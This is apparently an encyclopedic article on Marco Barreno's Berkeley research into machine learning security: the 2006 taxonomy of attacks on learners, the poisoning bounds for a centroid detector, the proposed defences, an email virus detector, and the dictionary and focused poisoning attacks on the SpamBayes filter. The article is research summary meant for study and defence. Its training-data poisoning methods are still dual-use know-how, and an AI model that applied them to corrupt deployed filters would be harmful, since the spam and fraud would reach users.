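# Marco Barreno and the Berkeley research on the security of machine learning

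## Doctoral study at Berkeley, 2002 to 2008

Marco Barreno is a computer scientist who worked on the security of machine learning as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. The field studies how an adversary can attack a system that learns from data, as a spammer might attack a spam filter, and how the system's owner can limit the damage. He is known mainly for one paper, on which he was first author. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) proposed a classification of such attacks when most researchers had looked at one attack or one kind of filter. His co-authors were Blaine Nelson, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar, all then at Berkeley.

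### From Dartmouth to Berkeley

Barreno received his A.B. from Dartmouth College in 2002. His senior honors thesis, advised by Sean W. Smith, dealt with adversaries but not with learning. *The Future of Cryptography Under Quantum Computers* (Barreno, 2002) was about what would be left of modern encryption if someone built a large quantum computer. Instead of examining particular ciphers, Barreno defined the basic tools of cryptography, such as public-key encryption and digital signatures, by which problems have to be easy for the user and which have to be hard for the attacker. He left open which problems are easy and considered a range of possibilities for quantum computers, from efficiently solving only what ordinary computers can to efficiently solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. He assumed throughout that the adversary knows the algorithm. At Berkeley in 2006, he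 and his co-authors made the same assumption about learning algorithms, as standard security practice.

Tygar was Barreno's doctoral adviser and chaired his dissertation committee, whose other members were Joseph and John Chuang. Berkeley awarded the PhD in spring 2008. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), Barreno calls Nelson "an instrumental partner in developing the concepts and results" of the research. He also thanks Sears for helping to define its early stages and Benjamin Rubinstein for helping to advance the later ones. Nelson wrote in his own dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), that the ideas and hard work of Barreno and Rubinstein had made it possible. Both dissertations incorporate the 2006 paper and a joint 2008 paper on spam filters, so those results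 should not be credited to either man alone. Nelson later moved to the University of Tübingen and Rubinstein to Microsoft Research, according to the affiliations listed in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey they wrote with Ling Huang, Joseph and Tygar.

Much of the support for the dissertation came through two research programmes: TRUST, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology, and DETERlab, a laboratory for cyber-defence experiments. TRUST received money from the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and many companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Symantec. DETERlab received money from the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force. California state grants and Siemens also contributed.

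Nelson says his own interest in the security question came from a practical project. He, Karl Chen, Steve Martin, Anil Sewani and Joseph had built a detector that watched outgoing email for signs that a virus had infected the sender's machine. It classified about 99 per cent of messages correctly on the viruses they tried. But the team had never considered that someone might slip malicious messages into the detector's training data, and Nelson says this oversight led to his first project on adversarial learning. His master's thesis of December 2005 analysed the problem for a very simple detector, and the 2006 paper included that analysis.

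### Classifiers and the assumption behind them

A classifier is a function that assigns each new item to a class. Barreno's work uses two classes. Harmful items, such as spam, viruses and network intrusions, are labelled 1, and benign items are labelled 0. A learning algorithm selects the function from a family of candidates using a training set, a collection of items with their correct labels. The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a benign item labelled harmful, such as a job offer that lands in the spam folder, and a false negative is a harmful item labelled benign, such as a virus that gets through.

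In the most common approach, the algorithm chooses the function f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the training set, where x is an item and y its correct label. The loss ℓ penalizes each wrong answer. The second term penalizes complexity, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the algorithm may produce something close to a lookup table, which is perfect on the training set but useless on anything else.

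The owner of a spam filter cares about its errors on future mail, whose labels nobody has yet, more than its errors on the training set. Under the stationarity assumption, the training data and later data come from the same distribution, so a low error rate in training is a reasonable sign of a low error rate on future mail.

Real data often drift without anyone intending it, but an adversary can break the assumption on purpose, through either the test data or the training data. A spammer can rewrite his messages until they no longer look like the spam in the training set. If the filter retrains on the mail it receives, he can also send messages designed to enter the training set and teach the filter something false. Barreno calls the analysis of learning under this broken assumption "the crux of the secure learning problem". Frequent retraining lets a filter follow changes in the data, but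 as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006, it also gives the adversary more chances to steer what the filter learns, and a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

### What others had shown by 2005

The earliest theoretical work on the subject known to Barreno and colleagues was a 1993 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. It used Leslie Valiant's framework of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which an algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a classifier whose error rate on new items is at most some chosen ε. Kearns and Li gave an adversary complete control over a fraction of the training examples and proved that, in general, the adversary can prevent success once that fraction reaches ε/(1+ε). For a target error rate of 5 per cent, this is about 4.8 per cent of the training set. For 1 per cent, it is just under 1 per cent, so an adversary who controls one training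 message in a hundred can, in the worst case, rule out any guarantee of 99 per cent accuracy. Barreno notes that not all learning systems fit Valiant's framework.

In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied an adversary who disguises items instead of corrupting the training set. They treated the contest as a game in which the learner incurs a cost to measure each feature of an item and the adversary incurs a cost to change it. They found the learner's best strategy against these disguises when both sides have complete information and some further assumptions hold. A spammer is unlikely to have complete information, and in 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how an adversary could get some of it by reverse engineering. They constructed algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an item, and built a similar attack on spam filters.

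These results did not provide a general account of attacks. Kearns and Li's adversary alters the training data, while the other two groups' adversaries alter the items that come later. Someone designing a new filter could not work out from these results which other attacks to expect, a gap that the 2006 classification addressed.

### Publications

The computer science bibliography dblp lists six papers under *Marco Barreno*, dated 2004 to 2010. The list below adds the dissertation and two works cited in it that dblp lacks, a 2006 workshop paper and a 2008 technical report.

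- 2004: Byung-Gon Chun, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Hoeteck Wee, Barreno, Christos Papadimitriou and John Kubiatowicz, *Selfish Caching in Distributed Systems*.
- 2006: Barreno, Nelson, Sears, Joseph and Tygar, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (March). Barreno, Nelson, Sears and Joseph, *User Model Transfer for Email Virus Detection*, the workshop paper (June).
- 2007: Barreno, Alvaro Cárdenas and Tygar, *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*.
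- 2008: Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar, *The Security of Machine Learning*, the technical report (April). Nelson, Barreno, Jack Chi, Joseph, Rubinstein, Udam Saini, Charles Sutton, Tygar and Kai Xia, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (April). The dissertation (May). Barreno, Peter Bartlett, Chi, Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein, Saini and Tygar, *Open Problems in the Security of Learning*.
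- 2010: Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar, *The Security of Machine Learning*, an article in the journal *Machine Learning* with the same title and authors as the 2008 report.

Barreno is listed first on four of the six papers in dblp. This is weak evidence of who did what, because alphabetical order would also have put him first on all four. The acknowledgments in the two dissertations are better evidence.

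### Two papers on other subjects

The 2004 and 2007 papers are not about attacks on learning. Chun and colleagues studied a network of servers that all need the same file. Each server can keep a copy, at a cost α, or fetch the file from the nearest server that has one, at a cost that grows with the distance. Each server minimises only its own cost. They proved that such a network always has a stable arrangement (a pure Nash equilibrium), in which no server gains by changing its choice alone, but that this arrangement can be very poor. For example, n servers might form two equal clusters, with no distance inside a cluster and a distance of α − 1 between the clusters. If one server holds a copy, no server in the other cluster will keep a second at cost α, since fetching costs only α − 1. With 100 servers and α = 10, the total cost is 10 + 50 × 9 = 460, whereas two copies, one per cluster, would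 cost 20. The ratio between the cost of the worst stable arrangement and that of the best possible one is called the "price of anarchy", and in this example it grows in proportion to the number of servers. In simulations, it was highest when the cost of a copy first exceeded the greatest distance between servers. If servers may pay a neighbour to keep a copy, the arrangement with the lowest total cost can always be made stable.

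The 2007 paper is closer to the rest of Barreno's work. A company that runs two virus detectors needs a way to decide what to do when they disagree about a message. Barreno and colleagues found the best rule for combining the outputs of several classifiers into one decision. Any such rule has a detection rate, the share of harmful items that set off the alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of benign items that do. Plotting the first against the second gives a ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, and the aim is the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

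The method starts from the joint outputs. Two classifiers have four of them, since each either fires (1) or stays silent (0). For each joint output, one divides its probability among harmful items by its probability among benign items. The quotient is the likelihood ratio. One then ranks the outputs by this ratio and lets the alarm sound for them from the top down, until the false alarms reach the tolerable limit. Here are the numbers for one of the authors' own examples, with running totals in the last two columns:

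| First and second classifier | Probability if harmful | Probability if benign | Likelihood ratio | Total detections | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 | 37.5% | 10% |
| 1, 1 | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 | 70% | 20% |
| 0, 0 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 90% | 70% |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |

If the company tolerates false alarms on 10 per cent of benign messages, the alarm should sound only when the first detector fires and the second is silent. This catches 37.5 per cent of the viruses. The more obvious rule, waiting until both fire, has the same false-alarm rate but catches 32.5 per cent. Sounding the alarm when either fires catches 80 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. Following the ranking catches 82 per cent at that same rate, by sounding the alarm whenever the first detector fires and, at random, six times in ten when both are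 silent.

Oddly, once the first detector's result is known, an alarm from the second makes a virus slightly less likely, whatever the first result was. This can't be seen from each detector's separate record. Taken alone, the second detector is slightly better than chance, with a detection rate of 42.5 per cent and a false alarm rate of 40 per cent.

The proof that no other rule can do better uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Each row of the table adds some detections and some false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is the number of detections per false alarm. When false alarms are limited, the best rule therefore starts with the rows that have the highest ratios. An earlier method by Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett used only the single classifiers and random mixtures of two of them. In the example it would reach 35 per cent detections at 10 per cent false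 alarms.

If the two classifiers err independently, the "both fire" and "either fires" rules are always on the best curve, but otherwise they may not be. In a second example, one of the best rules raises an alarm when the two classifiers agree, which no weighted vote can express.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar tried the method with five standard classifiers on four public datasets, and the combination outperformed all five on test data. The method becomes slow as classifiers are added, because each one doubles the number of joint outputs. The computation took under a minute for 20 classifiers, but they estimated it would take over 12 hours for 30 and almost a year and a half for 40. They estimated the probabilities the method needs by counting outcomes in the training set, and were unsure how well it would tolerate errors in those counts. Their proof assumes that the distribution of items is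 fixed, so an adversary who changes it can also disrupt the ranking.

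## The classification of attacks, 2006 to 2008

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno and colleagues asked whether adding learning to a system also adds a weakness. More specifically, they asked whether a spammer can get past a filter by using what he knows about how it learns, whether an attacker can make a detector so unreliable that its administrators switch it off, and what defences exist. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches network traffic for break-ins. They used "intrusion" for something aimed at a computer, such as a worm, and "attack" for something aimed at the learner that guards it, such as traffic sent to teach the detector to ignore the worm.

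### Three axes and eight classes

The classification places each attack on three axes:

- **Influence.** A Causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data. An Exploratory attack leaves the training alone and exploits the mistakes of the trained system.
- **Security violation.** An Integrity attack gets harmful items through (false negatives). An Availability attack denies service, usually by blocking benign items (false positives).
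- **Specificity.** A Targeted attack aims at one particular item, and an Indiscriminate attack at a broad class of items.

This is the 2008 wording. The 2006 definition of Availability was broader and covered errors of both kinds, as long as there were enough to make the system unusable. Two options on each of three axes give eight classes. Barreno considers Causative attacks the more fundamental kind because only a system that learns can be taught something false, whereas many systems do badly on cleverly altered input.

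The journal article *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates all four combinations of the first two axes with a spam filter that judges messages by their words. Suppose the attacker sells watches.

In a Causative Integrity attack, a spammer prepares the filter for a message he has not yet sent. For example, before sending the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", he sends the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter that checks only which words occur cannot distinguish them. If it learns that the first message is legitimate, it will let the pitch through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it is less effective for a word like "Viagra", which points strongly to spam.

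In a Causative Availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. The attacker's messages must enter the training set, which is often realistic because many filters train on all the mail they can get.

In an Exploratory Integrity attack, the spammer leaves the filter unchanged and rewrites his message until it gets through, for example by swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms. He needs some way to find out whether each version succeeds, and the rewritten message may attract fewer buyers.

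The example of an Exploratory Availability attack is the weakest of the four. The spammer sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounced messages, holiday replies and angry complaints. But these messages are not spam, so the filter makes no mistake by letting them in. Barreno and colleagues concede that attacks of this kind on learning components are uncommon, and suspect that someone who wants to deny service without influencing the training has easier ways to do it. Another of their examples fits better. Some filters analyse images, which is slow, so an attacker can delay the mail by sending many messages with pictures.

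The third axis splits each combination in two:

| Combination | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative Integrity | Prepare the filter for one particular spam message | Prepare it for any one of many variants |
| Causative Availability | Block one particular legitimate message | Block much of the legitimate mail |
| Exploratory Integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try many campaigns and see which get through |
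| Exploratory Availability | Flood one person's inbox | Flood any of several inboxes, say at one company |

Sorting known attacks this way also showed which types few people had studied. Spammers mostly used Exploratory Integrity attacks, which researchers had studied in detail. Partly for this reason, the Berkeley group developed two Causative Availability attacks, the dictionary attack and the focused attack, against the open-source spam filter SpamBayes.

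### How much work an attack takes

Barreno and colleagues also analysed one attack mathematically, a Targeted Causative Integrity attack on a very simple detector. They chose this detector because it could be analysed exactly, and did not present it as the state of the art.

The detector represents each item as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training points and labels everything outside the sphere harmful. Each time it retrains, it adds only the new points that fall inside the current sphere and keeps all the old ones. The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers a harmful item that starts outside it. He knows the algorithm, its features and its current state, and he supplies every new point once the attack begins.

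He cannot simply submit points at the target, because the detector would reject them. His best strategy is to place them on the edge of the sphere, exactly in the direction of the target. If the training set holds M₁ points after the first retraining, M₂ after the second and so on, the i-th retraining moves the centre by 1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ radii. With no data before the attack, the first retraining moves it a full radius. After T retrainings the centre has moved a total of D radii:

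D = T − Σ Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ, summed from i = 2 to T

Each point pulls the centre forward but also adds weight that later points have to shift. The attacker does best if the training set grows by the same factor each time, and this leads to a lower bound on the total number of points M he needs:

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

As T grows, the bound falls towards e^(D−1).

An attacker needs fewer points if he can spread them over more retrainings. Suppose the target lies four radii from the centre, so the centre must move three radii. With four retrainings, the lower bound is 3³ = 27 points. The attacker can achieve this by adding 1, 2, 6 and 18 points. The first batch moves the centre by one radius, and each later batch moves it by two thirds of a radius. With five retrainings he needs only 16 points (1, 1, 2, 4 and 8). With unlimited retrainings the bound is about 7.4, but he actually needs 11 points,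 added one at a time, because he cannot add a fraction of a point.

These numbers are small because the detector starts with no data. If it already has N legitimate training points, the bound becomes

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 initial points, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 19,086 attack points, even with unlimited time. Nelson later gave the bound for a limited number of retrainings T, N((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1), which is about 34,400 points for ten retrainings and 255,000 for four. Since D is measured in radii, an attacker needs more points to move a smaller sphere the same distance.

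This looks like good news for the defender, but it depends on the detector never discarding old data. Nelson acknowledged that such a detector adapts less and less to genuine changes as its data accumulate. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, examined what happens when it does discard old data. They first proved the exponential bound again for a detector that keeps everything. Then they fixed the number of points in memory at n, so that each new point replaces an old one, and found that i attack points now move the centre by i/n radii. The attacker's work grows only in proportion to the distance:

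| Displacement in radii | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything (1,000 initial points) | Attack points needed if it holds 1,000 points at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The right-hand column applies if each new point replaces a point at the average position, and it also holds on average if the detector drops a point at random. In simulations with 100 training points, the displacement still grew linearly when the detector dropped the old point nearest to the new one, even though this rule preserves the variety of the data. The displacement grew faster the more features the data had.

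The other strong assumption, that every new point comes from the attacker, makes the defender's position look worse than it usually is. Kloft and Laskov proved that if the detector accepts all legitimate points, an attacker who supplies a fraction ν of the new points can expect to move the centre by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long he continues. With 10 per cent of the data he can expect to move it by at most 0.11 radii, and he would need at least 75 per cent to expect to move it by three. Limiting the attacker's share of the data therefore looks like better protection than the exponential bound for a detector that must keep up with changing traffic.

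### The game between defender and attacker

The 2006 classification did not set out who acts when, or what each side stands to lose. The 2008 technical report and the dissertation added both, by describing an attack as a game. In Barreno's Exploratory version, it goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the items that the classifier will face after training.
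3. The defender collects a training set X, which the attacker does not influence, and H produces a classifier f from it.
4. A_E determines the distribution of the later items, using whatever the attacker knows about X and f.
5. The classifier labels a sample of these items, and each side incurs its costs.

The defender's total cost is

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The sum runs over the later items, and C is the cost of labelling an item x as f(x) when its correct label is y.

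In the Causative version, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T at step 2 that determines the distribution of the training set. The rest of the game stays the same, but the attacker now influences both the classifier and the items it has to classify.

The influence axis therefore determines whether the attacker can act before the classifier exists or only afterwards, though the defender commits first in both versions. The other two axes determine where the cost function C is high. An Integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives, and an Availability attack puts them on false positives. A Targeted attack concentrates them on a few items, while an Indiscriminate attack spreads them widely. For example, if a rival wants to keep a particular job offer from reaching a candidate, almost all of the cost lies in labelling that message as spam.

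How much information A_E can use depends on the setting. The attacker may know the classifier completely or only the family it belongs to. He may also be able to probe it by submitting items and observing how it labels them. If the players repeat the game, each knows what happened in earlier rounds and tries to minimise its accumulated cost.

Barreno did not work out the best strategies for either version, so the game is more a way of stating a problem than a result. It does help expose hidden assumptions. For instance, Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 defence anticipates how a spammer would disguise messages against the original filter. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that, in the game's terms, the A_E of Dalvi's attacker cannot take the improved classifier f into account. If the spammer disguises nothing, the improved filter misclassifies some messages that the original classified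 correctly. Huang and colleagues later merged the two versions into a single game, in which an Exploratory attacker does not use A_T.

### Defences and what they cost

Barreno and colleagues described the defences in their 2006 paper as speculative. Against Causative attacks, they proposed a penalty on complexity, the λ term in the training formula, because a simpler classifier gives an adversary less to exploit. The penalty also reduces the influence of legitimate data on what the system learns. Against Exploratory attacks, they proposed hiding information from the attacker. The defender could also plant false information, for example by letting the attacker believe that the detector cannot detect a certain intrusion. A sudden rise in that intrusion would then reveal the attacker.

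The list was longer by 2008. Barreno expected a trade-off in every case, because changes that make an algorithm more robust against the worst attacks often make it less effective on average.

A defender can keep the training data, the features or the type of classifier secret. Hiding the training data may not help much, because it should resemble real data, which an attacker can often see. Barreno also worried that such secrecy might be "security through obscurity", which security experts usually reject. Good encryption also depends on secrecy, but only of the key. He left open whether hiding anything in a learning system could make the attacker's task as hard as guessing a key.

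A randomised classifier gives each item a probability of being labelled harmful, then picks the label at random according to that probability. A single answer therefore reveals less to an attacker who probes the classifier, though in principle he can still get the same information with more work. Randomising also limits how long he can use a blind spot. If a filter catches 5 per cent of the messages there, the chance that 50 in a row get through is about 8 per cent. However, randomising causes more errors on ordinary data, and in 2010 Barreno and colleagues added that the method probably suits only a small number of situations.

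A defender can limit the feedback an attacker receives. A mail system, for example, can stop sending bounce messages and stop loading remote images, both of which may tell a spammer that his message arrived. No one can block all such feedback, so this only increases the attacker's work. The defender could also send false feedback to mislead the attacker. Barreno thought this possible in some settings but did not test it.

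Barreno proposed using robust statistics against Causative attacks. This branch of statistics looks for methods whose results a small share of bad data cannot change much. For example, the mean of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 is 12. If an attacker replaces the 14 with 1,000, the mean rises to about 209, but the median is still 12. Two measures that help in choosing a method are the breakdown point, which is the share of the data an attacker must control to push the result wherever he likes, and the influence function, which measures how strongly contamination affects the result. The approach assumes that most of the data come from a known model. Nelson notes an inherent trade-off between robustness and performance.

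If the attacker controls all the training data, robust statistics no longer help. The defender can then run several classifiers, or "experts", each built to resist attack in a different way, and combine their predictions. In each round, the defender updates each expert's weight according to its record, the attacker chooses a distribution of items, and the combined classifier labels an item drawn from it. The combined classifier's regret is its total loss minus that of the expert that did best overall. If the best expert makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 messages and the combined classifier makes 300, the regret is 100, or 0.01 per message. For some versions of this game, some methods have an average regret that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, so the attacker has to beat all the experts to beat the combined classifier.

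Low regret, however, only guarantees performance relative to the best expert, so if every expert fails, the combination fails too. Barreno treats the quality of the experts as a separate problem for the other defences to solve. In 2010 he and his colleagues added a different type of defence, RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which discards training examples that make the classifier measurably worse.

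### Limits of the scheme

The classification assumes that every item is either harmful or benign, which does not quite fit SpamBayes because it has a third label, "unsure". Barreno and colleagues replied that the analysis of errors is hard to extend to more classes, and that most systems basically separate messages the user will see from messages the user will never see. They left the extension to future work. Their argument is reasonable for many filters but less convincing for SpamBayes. Barreno writes in his dissertation that some email programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, and that too many unsure messages are almost as troublesome as too many outright errors.

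A second difficulty is that the eight classes have no sharp borders. For example, an attack that blocks all mail from one company is neither clearly Targeted nor clearly Indiscriminate. The Berkeley researchers themselves describe each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum, and Nelson says he uses the two-way groupings for simplicity.

Integrity and Availability attacks can also be hard to tell apart. A spammer may make a filter block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off, which lets all his spam through. Under the scheme, this is an Availability attack, although his aim is usually associated with Integrity. The axis had no category for attacks that extract confidential information from a classifier until Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation in 2011.

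Barreno usually treats the game as zero-sum, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. He concedes that real gains and losses rarely balance exactly, but argues that the assumption makes the analysis easier and is a good approximation, because the attacker and the defender would not be adversaries if their goals aligned. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues went further and said that their arguments "extend easily to arbitrary cost functions".

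That seems right for the definition of the game, since C can take any form and each side can have its own. But the assumption can make it easy to miss a useful option for the defender. A heavily disguised advertisement may waste as much of the reader's time as a plain one but sell fewer watches. If the two sides have separate costs, a filter that forces spammers into such disguises can succeed by making spam unprofitable, even if some still gets through.

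## Experiments on spam filters and email viruses, 2006 to 2008

In June 2006, three months after the classification of attacks appeared, Barreno, Nelson, Sears and Joseph published a study of an email virus detector. Barreno later made it chapter 4 of his dissertation, where it serves as an example of a defence against Exploratory Integrity attacks. The group's attacks on SpamBayes followed in 2008.

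### A virus detector that learns from all users

Antivirus programs of the time mostly recognised a virus by its signature, a pattern that analysts wrote by hand once they had a sample. When MyDoom.BB broke out in February 2005, vendors took over seven hours on average to produce a signature, and the slowest finished more than 17 hours after the fastest. A detector that learns what normal email looks like might catch a virus that no analyst has seen. Like the group's earlier detector, it would monitor an organisation's outgoing email for signs of infection.

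Such a detector can learn one model of normal email for the whole organisation. This gives it plenty of data, but someone with unusual habits may look infected. It can also learn a separate model for each user, which should be more accurate in the long run but has almost no data on a new employee.

Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003, offers a compromise. LDA originally modelled each document as a mixture of topics, with each topic favouring certain words. Barreno and colleagues replaced documents with users and words with emails, so a topic became a style of email. One topic the algorithm found consisted mainly of long forwarded messages, and another of short messages with an empty or one-word subject line. All users share the same topics, but each user mixes them in different proportions.

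For a new user, LDA starts from the proportions in the whole population and moves towards the user's own as emails accumulate. If the topic of each email were known, the expected share of topic k after n emails would be

(αₖ + tₖ) / (Σα + n)

Here tₖ is the number of the user's emails on topic k, and the α values, which LDA estimates from all users, act like counts of imaginary earlier emails. Suppose there are only two topics, forwarded messages with α = 6 and short notes with α = 4. Before a user has sent any emails, her expected share of notes is 4/10, or 40 per cent. If her first 10 emails are all notes, the share rises to 14/20, or 70 per cent, and if her first 90 are all notes, it rises to 94 per cent. In practice the topics are hidden, so the program has to estimate them too.

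The detector described each email by ten numbers. Five came from the email itself, such as the length of its subject line and the number of links, and five from the sender's last five emails, such as the number of recipients and how much the length of the text varied. The researchers' version of the data did not include attachments. They also left out features that a virus could easily fake, such as the number of different sender addresses, and Barreno calls the results "somewhat pessimistic" for this reason. The detector used two LDA models, one of normal users and one of known viruses, and labelled an email a virus if it was more likely under the virus model.

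The normal email came from 151 employees of Enron, the energy company whose correspondence became public as trial evidence. The viral email came from recordings of nine real viruses, each running on a virtual machine with a real person's address book. For each test, the researchers trained the detector on eight viruses and a random group of employees. They then inserted 100 emails from the ninth virus into the email of an employee outside the group. Before the test, the detector could learn from up to 50 of this employee's earlier emails.

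They compared LDA with three other methods. The global model has topics, but the same proportions for everyone. The per-user model learns both topics and proportions separately for each person. The third method, a linear support vector machine, separates the two classes by a weighted sum of the features. These are the final error rates:

| | LDA | Global model | Per-user model | Support vector machine |
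|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: Bagle.a, Bagle.g, MyDoom.u, Netsky.d, Sobig.f | 2–3% | 2–3% | 2–4% | 22–23% |
| Missed: BubbleBoy | 3% | 7% | 21% | 23% |
| Missed: MyDoom.b | 26% | 22% | 9% | 89% |
| Missed: Bagle.f | 33% | 28% | 14% | 38% |
| Missed: MyDoom.m | 81% | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| Normal emails labelled as viruses (average of nine tests) | 16% | 15% | 19% | 5% |

LDA did about as well as the simpler global model. It missed fewer emails from two viruses, more from two others and the same share from the remaining five, and it raised slightly more false alarms in all nine tests. Both models had an advantage over the per-user model on a new user's first emails, because the per-user model labelled nearly all of them as viruses.

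Barreno acknowledges most of this. He notes that LDA did not improve significantly over the course of the 50 emails, and that the per-user model tended to do no better than the global one even at the end. He suggests that 50 emails were too few, or that the ten features did not capture what distinguishes one person's email from another's. He conjectures that LDA would consistently beat the global model with better features and perhaps more email, but the dataset was too small to test the effect of more email.

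All four methods did badly on MyDoom.m, which varies its subject lines and text widely. LDA missed 81 per cent of its emails, and the best method missed 74 per cent. According to figures in Nelson's dissertation, the group's earlier virus detector had missed only 2 per cent of this virus's emails and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal ones. Three of that detector's seven features concerned attachments, and it passed suspicious messages to a second classifier. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the choice of features may matter more than how a detector combines data from different users.

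In the abstract of his dissertation, Barreno writes that the defence uses both global and local information and "successfully captures many viruses designed to evade detection". It did catch many viruses, since LDA missed only 2 or 3 per cent of the emails from six of the nine. But the global model did equally well on five of those six, so there is little evidence that combining the two kinds of information helped. The abstract omits the false alarm rate of 16 per cent, at which an employee who sends 25 emails a day would set off about four false alarms. All nine viruses were also older than the detector, so their creators could not have adapted to it.

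### How SpamBayes scores a message

The results in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson and eight co-authors, are much clearer. Nelson and colleagues chose SpamBayes because it relies entirely on learning, researchers knew it well, and it had over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and one component of SpamAssassin use the same learning method, so similar attacks may work on them, though SpamAssassin also has other ways to recognise spam.

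SpamBayes splits each message into words and similar pieces, such as parts of web addresses, and records which ones occur but not how often. For each word it then calculates a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = H·s / (H·s + S·h)

H and S are the numbers of ham and spam messages in the training set, and h and s are the numbers of those that contain the word.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 20 of the ham messages and 1 of the spam messages. Its score is 5,000 / (5,000 + 100,000), or about 0.05, so it is good evidence of ham. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. Now 102 of the 5,101 spam messages contain the word, and its score becomes 510,000 / (510,000 + 102,020), or about 0.83. The word is now evidence of spam, although the attacker supplied only 1 per cent of the messages.

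The scores of common words are much harder to shift. If a word occurs in 2,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attacker therefore gains most from words that are rare in the training set but will appear in future ham.

SpamBayes also smooths the scores by pulling each one towards 0.5, as if the filter had already seen the word once with a score of 0.5. With the default settings, a word seen once, in a spam message, scores 0.75 instead of 1. In the example above, smoothing changes the first score from 0.05 to 0.07 and leaves the second at 0.83, so it does little to stop this attack.

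To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a statistical test by Ronald Fisher:

I = (1 + A − B) / 2, where A = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

Here f(w) is the smoothed score of a word, and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom for n words. A is close to 1 when the words indicate spam. B is the same quantity with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), so it is close to 1 when the words indicate ham. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

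For example, a legitimate message with ten such words, each scoring 0.05, has an I of almost 0. If an attack raises all ten scores to 0.83, I rises to 0.99 and the message goes to the spam folder. If the attack raises only five of the ten, I is 0.24, which is still high enough for the filter to label the message unsure.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Both attacks use spam to train the filter to block legitimate mail. In the dictionary attack, each message contains a huge list of words, so the filter learns to block legitimate mail of all kinds. The attack has little effect on how the filter labels spam, so a spammer benefits only if the user stops using the filter or has to search the spam folder for lost mail.

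The focused attack targets a single message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client could send the client spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. If bids follow a common template, he can guess more of these words.

Nelson and colleagues derived both attacks from the same optimisation problem. Let p describe what the attacker knows about the victim's next legitimate message m, as the probability that each word will appear in it. The attacker chooses an attack message a to solve

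maximise E[I_a(m)] over a, with m drawn from p

where I_a is the message score after the filter has trained on a. Two properties of SpamBayes make this easy. Adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The attacker therefore loses nothing by adding another word.

If the attacker knows nothing about the next message, he should include every possible word. No one can send such a message, but a dictionary of the victim's language is a good approximation. If he knows exactly which words the next message will contain, he can get the same effect with a much shorter message containing only those words. Most attackers would have partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's profession. The paper left the question of the best attack of limited length for future work.

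The second property does not hold exactly. Nelson later pointed out that SpamBayes uses only the words with the most extreme scores, so raising one word's score can change which words it uses. Strictly speaking, the attacks are optimal for a slightly simplified version of the filter.

### Results of the dictionary attack

The email came from a public collection prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The collection contained 39,399 legitimate messages ("ham") and 52,790 spam messages, and much of it came from Enron. The researchers built inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested the filter on messages it had not trained on.

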